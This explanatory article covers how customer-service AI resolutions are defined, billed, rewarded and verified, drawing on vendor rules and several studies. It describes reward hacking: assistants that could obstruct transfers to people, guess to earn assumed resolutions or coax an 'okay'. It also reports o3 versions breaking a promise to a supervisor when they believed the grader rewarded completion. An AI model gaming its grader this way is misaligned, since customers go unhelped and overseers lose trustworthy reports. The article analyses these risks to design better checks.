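| Customer's confirmation | 40% |

The containment rate includes 300 customers who never got the right refund. Customer confirmation gives the lowest rate, but a quarter of the people who said thanks hadn't received the right refund either. In practice the shop would audit only a sample, and an audit of 100 conversations could easily give a result anywhere from 46% to 66%.

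Two measures can also give similar rates while scoring individual conversations differently. The 62% without repeat contact includes 100 customers for whom the assistant issued no refund, and the 60% with a refund on record includes none of them. This difference matters little for a monthly report but a lot for a reward, because training depends on which conversations score well.

### How sellers define a resolution

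Some companies pay for customer-service AI per resolved conversation, so their suppliers have to publish a definition of a resolution. Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution for its assistant, Fin. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, the customer can confirm a resolution with a message such as "Ok thanks", or Intercom assumes one, at the same price, if she leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. A customer who leaves because the answer frustrated her therefore counts as a resolution, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes her to a person. When companies use Fin with another supplier's help-desk software, Intercom assumes a resolution after 24 hours of silence, according to Fin's pricing page. SparrowDesk, another supplier, also waits 24 hours.

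Other rules in Intercom's document limit these charges. If the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the resolution, even in a later billing period. It charges nothing if Fin's last message was a clarifying question that the customer never answered.

The rules are less consistent when a customer asks for a person. Sher writes that Intercom doesn't charge if the customer explicitly asks for a person. But a company can have Fin collect details before the transfer, and if the customer then stops replying, Intercom counts the conversation as resolved and bills for it, according to the same document. On phone calls, Intercom doesn't charge for Fin if the caller asks for a person or hangs up during the transfer.

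At Intercom's price, the shop would pay $742.50 for 750 confirmed or assumed resolutions. If the 150 of these customers who contact the shop again all do so in their original conversations, the bill falls to $594, which still includes charges for 120 customers who never got the right refund.

Zendesk, which sells help-desk software, has tightened its definition of a resolved conversation. An early version counted a conversation as resolved if the bot had recommended an article or generated a reply, the conversation had not been transferred and the customer had been silent for 72 hours. Zendesk later added an automated check that the reply was relevant. Since 18 May 2026, it has used a language model to check, after the 72 hours, whether each conversation satisfactorily resolved the request. Zendesk calls those that pass "verified resolutions" and counts them against the client company's paid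 allowance. It calls the rest "contained resolutions" and doesn't count them. In the refund example, this check would probably remove many of the 150 customers who gave up, because the transcripts show that they got no refund, but it could not detect the 60 refunds that the bank later rejected.

A seller that charges per resolution earns more when "resolution" is defined broadly. The seller also writes the definition, and Zendesk runs the model that applies it. Buyers can inspect the results, since Intercom lists every conversation it has charged for. A seller that bills for too many failures will lose business. However, the buyer saves money whenever a customer doesn't reach its staff, so neither party loses much immediately when a customer gives up, and the customer has no say in the contract.

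Sometimes the outcome a company pays for is the opposite of what the customer asked for. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* lists "a saved cancellation" among the results a company might pay for. A customer who calls to cancel a subscription and ends up keeping it may be pleased with a lower price, or may have grown tired of arguing.

### What a system would learn from each definition

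These documents describe how the companies charge, not how they train their systems. But the same definitions would be convenient to use as rewards, because software can apply them to every conversation.

Rewarding containment would teach a dialogue system to make human agents hard to reach. Suppose the system earns 1 if a conversation ends without a transfer to a human agent and 0 otherwise, and a customer asks for a person. The system earns nothing if it connects her immediately. If it first asks about her order, and each question makes 20% of the remaining customers give up, it earns an average of 0.2 by asking one question and 0.67 by asking five.

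If the reward followed Intercom's billing rule, assumed resolutions would discourage clarifying questions. Suppose the assistant doesn't know which of two orders the customer means, and 40% of customers leave after its next message, whatever it is. The customers who leave all count as resolutions if the assistant guesses, including the half for whom it guessed wrong, but none of them count if it asks which order they mean.

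A system rewarded when customers don't make contact again within seven days could tell everyone to wait ten days before asking about a refund. One rewarded for refunds in the records could issue them to people who only had a question. A system can also easily get a customer's confirmation without solving the problem. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reproduces a rubric for automated audits of customer calls that checks for a resolution and for an acknowledgement such as "okay" or "alright" before the call ends. A system trained on this rubric could finish with a remark that people would naturally answer with "okay".

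Gupta and colleagues note that a company can raise satisfaction scores by sending difficult cases and frustrated customers straight to people, but this lowers the self-service rate. Nubank measures satisfaction with its AI and with its human experts separately, so the AI's score would improve if the AI handled only easy cases.

Orange published a reward that balances these incentives in *Enhanced Monitoring Tools and Online Dialogue Optimisation* (Putois, Laroche and Bretier, 2010). The paper describes 1013+, a French telephone line that booked technicians' visits for faulty landlines and, from October 2009, learned from its callers. The system earned 30 points for an appointment, 10 for a transfer to a human operator and nothing if the caller hung up. It lost 1 point each time it failed to hear or understand the caller.

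If persisting can end only in an appointment or a hang-up, it is better than an immediate transfer only when the chance of an appointment is above one in three. Putting obstacles before a transfer also lowers the expected reward. For example, a question that makes 20% of callers give up reduces the expected value of a transfer from 10 points to 8.

The share of calls that ended in an appointment rose from 51% under random choices to 70% under the learned policy. Transfers fell from about 36% to about 20%. Calls that ended in neither fell from roughly 13% to roughly 10%, so the system doesn't seem to have reduced transfers by driving callers away. Random choice is a weak baseline, but the completion figures are unusually reliable for a commercial system because callers had to accept a time slot explicitly.

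### Outcomes that arrive days later

The 1013+ phone service received its reward when the caller accepted an appointment rather than when the technician repaired the line. Refunds have the same problem, since the bank may reject one after the customer has ended the conversation. If designers want the reward to reflect the final outcome, they have to decide how to discount the delayed reward and which conversation should receive it.

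Discounting by turns represents delay within a conversation. It gives arbitrary results if the designer extends it to the days that follow. At a discount factor of 0.95, counting each day as one more turn reduces the reward for a refund after five days to 77% of its value. Counting each hour as a turn reduces it to 0.2%. Separate factors avoid this:

reward = S × γ^turns × δ^days

where S is the reward for success and δ represents how much the customer minds waiting. With δ at 0.99, five days reduce the reward by about 5%.

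The day count should include only the time the customer waits. If the money arrives on the second day but the company waits until the fourteenth to make sure the bank hasn't rejected the payment, the extra twelve days make no difference to her and shouldn't lower the reward.

A late result should count toward the reward for the conversation that caused it. Suppose the customer returns on day six because the refund failed, and the assistant issues a new one. If each conversation earns a full reward, the system receives twice as much as it would have for getting the refund right the first time. Linking both conversations to the same order, and giving one reward for the order, removes the incentive to get the first refund wrong.

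The simplest way to handle the delay is to wait until the result is certain before training on a conversation. By then the policy may have changed, so it learns from decisions it would no longer make. The designer can instead give a provisional reward and correct it later. If 90% of similar refunds succeed and success is worth 20 points, the conversation earns 18 points at first, then gains 2 if the refund arrives or loses 18 if it doesn't. The total is right in both cases, but a new kind of failure still earns the provisional 18 points until the correction is made.

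The waiting period also has to be the same for good and bad results. A customer may complain the next day, while the company can confirm a success only after two weeks. If the company trained after one week on every conversation with a known result, almost all of those conversations would be failures.

Companies disclose very little about discounting. Putois and colleagues list the four amounts in the 1013+ reward but no discount factor. Gupta and colleagues improved Nubank's assistants by revising their instructions and tools, and leave further training of the models to future work, so their method has no return to discount. The blogger derekchen14 writes that practical training for dialogue often omits discount factors. Bao and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.95 per turn in a new method for dividing credit between turns, but they trained on simulated users.

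### Simulated users as a substitute for verification

A simulated user has a known goal, so a developer can verify completion before any customer uses the system. The check is useful only if the system would do about as well with real people.

Phan and colleagues compared real and simulated users on τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real users and 82.4% to 84.4% of those with leading language models playing the users, so about half of the failures did not appear in simulation. Two small models that had not been trained to play users had the opposite effect, lowering success by 16.0 and 14.9 points. The leading models are too cooperative because their developers trained them to be helpful and explicit, while real users leave things out and change their minds.

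Simulators trained for the purpose came closer, within 10.3 points of the real success rate. Phan and colleagues trained one, MIMESIS, on human conversations and on users' reports of why they wrote each message. They also rewarded it for 13 kinds of realistic behaviour, such as adding new requirements mid-conversation or not answering clarifying questions properly. Across eight environments, agents trained with MIMESIS outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine other simulators. The improvement is therefore not specific to one simulator, although these tests did not involve real users.

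The result partly answers Paek's objection to testing a policy on the simulated user that trained it. Paek also cites an experiment in which policies trained on a poor simulator did well with it but failed with a better one, while policies trained on the better simulator did well with both. Testing on a second simulator is therefore most informative if it is more realistic than the first. A larger language model isn't necessarily more realistic. In a preliminary experiment by Bao and colleagues, agents trained with a smaller or a larger model as the user each did better with their own simulator at first, but the order had reversed after twice as much training.

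The main experiment in the same study tested how well an agent performs when it misses part of what the user says. Bao and colleagues replaced 20% or 40% of the sentences in the simulated user's replies with a note that they were inaudible. The simulated user wasn't told which sentences were missing. An agent trained with complete replies solved 53.9% of retail tasks when it received complete replies and 41.2% when 40% of sentences were missing.

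Training with incomplete replies did not help. An agent trained with 40% of sentences missing solved 39.2% of tasks under the same conditions. On booking tasks, agents whose instructions warned that replies might be incomplete asked five times as often after a missing sentence, but their success rate changed by less than two percentage points either way. The agents often failed to recognise which details they lacked.

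The researchers then had the agent write down before each action what the task required, what was missing and what it had already tried. Training compared turns from different attempts that had reached the same situation. With 40% of sentences missing, the method raised a small model's success on booking tasks from 72.0% to 76.8%. Three runs of the same configuration differed by as much as 6.1 points, so the gain could be chance. The drop caused by missing information is much better established, because it appeared for every agent. A developer who tests only with complete replies will overestimate how well a system performs with real ones.

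### Estimating a new policy's results from old logs

Logs of real conversations avoid the problem of unrealistic users, but they record only what the old policy did. To estimate how a new policy would have performed, a company can give more weight to turns in which the old policy happened to act as the new one would. The weight of a turn is

w = π(a) / π_b(a)

where π(a) is the new policy's probability of taking the logged action a, and π_b(a) is the old policy's. The estimate is Σwr / Σw, the weighted average of the rewards r. If the old policy looked up information in one of every four similar turns and the new one always would, those turns have a weight of 4 and the others have a weight of 0. If the old policy never looked anything up in a certain situation, the logs contain no evidence about what would have happened.

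Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, applied this kind of estimate to an AI health coach that could analyse data from wearable devices, search the web and send reminders. Seven students used it for 350 turns and rated 280 of them. The researchers compared a policy that always used a tool with one that never did. The reward combined ratings, tool results and a small engagement score, with weights that depended on the user's health literacy. Always using a tool scored 0.304 on average, compared with 0.044 for never using one.

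For users with low health literacy but high confidence in their ability to cope, the same policy lowered both parts of the reward, the objective score by 0.315 and satisfaction by 1.436 on a standardised scale. A company that looked only at the average would have adopted the policy and made the coach worse for these users.

The evidence for both results is thin. The 95% confidence interval for the average score of 0.304 is 0.001 to 0.524, which overlaps with the other policy's interval. Without the literacy weights, always using a tool did slightly worse on both the objective score and satisfaction, so its advantage depends on how the researchers combined the two measures. They also divided seven people into four groups, so at least one group had at most one member. Because the method evaluates each turn separately, it misses effects on later turns. The study is a good argument for reporting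 results by group, but it can't establish which patients would benefit from a coach that uses tools less.

### Developers' objections to learned policies

Even a policy with good results in logs or simulations may not convince the people who maintain it. Paek compared this to speech recognition, where commercial developers preferred hand-written grammars to statistical language models, although the statistical models were older. They knew how to change a grammar and could predict the result. Paek thought developers would give up control of the dialogue only if someone convinced them that learned policies always beat their own, in every domain.

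Putois and colleagues describe the same resistance from developers, who expected to specify what a system would do in every situation and regarded a policy that learned the whole dialogue as an uncontrollable black box. On the 1013+ line, developers therefore wrote several acceptable alternatives for certain steps, and the system learned only which to choose. Their design software displayed the results of each alternative on the flow chart of the call. The system learned, for example, to propose an appointment time instead of asking the caller to suggest one. Asking led callers to hesitate or discuss the question with someone in the room, which the speech recogniser handled badly. Developers could understand this result and reuse it elsewhere.

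Orange's article reports that industry developers still preferred simple systems they could read and maintain, even though learned systems had halved the number of failed dialogues.

Companies now deploy language models that are harder to inspect than any of these policies, and try to control them in other ways. At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues turned the procedures for human staff into step-by-step routines, put fixed sequences of database queries into ordinary code, and versioned each part of the instructions separately. Even so, when they replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, the assistant unexpectedly stopped looking up customer data before replying unless its instructions told it to. They could fix this by adding one instruction, whereas Paek's developers might have had to change the reward and retrain the policy.

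### Models that aim at the grader

An automatic verifier becomes less reliable if the model it checks has learned to work out what the verifier rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning encourages this. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, then trained copies of each on invented documents about what its grader rewards and what other people want. In one test, some documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others stated the reverse.

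Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also taught the models conflicting preferences about harmless coding style choices. On average across 14 evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against the company's leadership, while their preferences between the other parties changed much less. The trend was weak or uncertain on some evaluations.

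These were coding tasks, and a released model would have had safety training, so the percentages don't apply to customer service. But the experiment is a reason to distrust a good score from a verifier whose criteria the model can infer. If the model infers that the verifier checks for an "okay" from the customer, it may optimize for getting one. A stricter verifier may only change what the model optimizes for. Audited conversations may also be better than the rest if the model can tell which ones staff will read, so the company should choose which conversations to audit at random after they end.

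### Comparing the remedies

The refund example shows how the remedies differ. The table gives the four groups of customers whom the assistant failed without transferring them.

| Remedy | Wrong amount (40) | Bank rejects the refund (60) | Gives up (150) | Asks for a person, then gives up (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge reads the transcript | only if the text contains the correct amount | missed | usually caught | usually caught |
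| Staff read the transcript and records the same day | caught | missed | caught | caught |
| Software checks after two weeks whether the refund arrived | caught if it has the correct amount | caught | caught if it knows what the customer wanted | caught if it knows what the customer wanted |
| The shop asks the customer after two weeks | caught if she has noticed | caught if she has noticed | caught | caught |

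When the final outcome is recorded, the delayed check is the best basis for a reward because it covers every conversation and is hard to game. The check also requires a record of the customer's goal. The assistant can create one by restating the request and asking the customer to confirm it before doing anything else, which adds a turn to the conversation. Surveys cover the most kinds of failure, but few customers answer them.

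For requests that leave no such record, a company needs LLM judges and people to check them. At Nubank, three analysts labelled each example and the majority decided. One judge with hand-written instructions was less accurate than always giving the most common answer (68.9% against 77.8%). After a program revised the instructions using the analysts' explanations, that judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%, and accuracy across the four judges with published figures ranged from 73.0% to 88.9%. Different language models also agreed much more closely with each other under revised instructions, though models that agree may be making the same mistakes.

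An audit can correct for a judge's errors. If the judge passes a share *a* of the conversations that solved the problem and a share *b* of those that didn't, then

true success rate = (share passed − b) / (a − b)

Suppose *a* is 90%, *b* is 30% and the judge passes 60% of conversations. The true rate is then 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%. Now suppose the company trains the assistant on the judge's verdicts, and the assistant learns to sound conclusive when it has solved nothing. The true rate stays at 50%, but *b* rises to 60%, so the judge passes 75% of conversations. With the old value of *b*, the formula gives a success rate of 75%. The company therefore has to remeasure *b* after each round of training. Estimating it to within 5 points takes more than 300 unsolved conversations.

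Randomised tests on real customers are the best protection against relying on an unrealistic simulator or old logs. Nubank gave each new version of its card-delivery assistant 1% of traffic at first and increased the share later. Versions that failed fewer of the judges' checks tended to have more satisfied customers. The best version raised the satisfaction score by 37 points and the self-service rate by 29 over the original assistant, so improving one does not have to reduce the other. The original could only search help articles and transfer customers, which left plenty of room to improve both.

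In a test like this, the company should compare all customers assigned to each version, including those the version transferred. Otherwise a version can look better by transferring the difficult ones. Random assignment also doesn't fix a bad measure. If the shop judged its assistants by repeat contact within seven days, the version that tells customers to wait ten days would score best.
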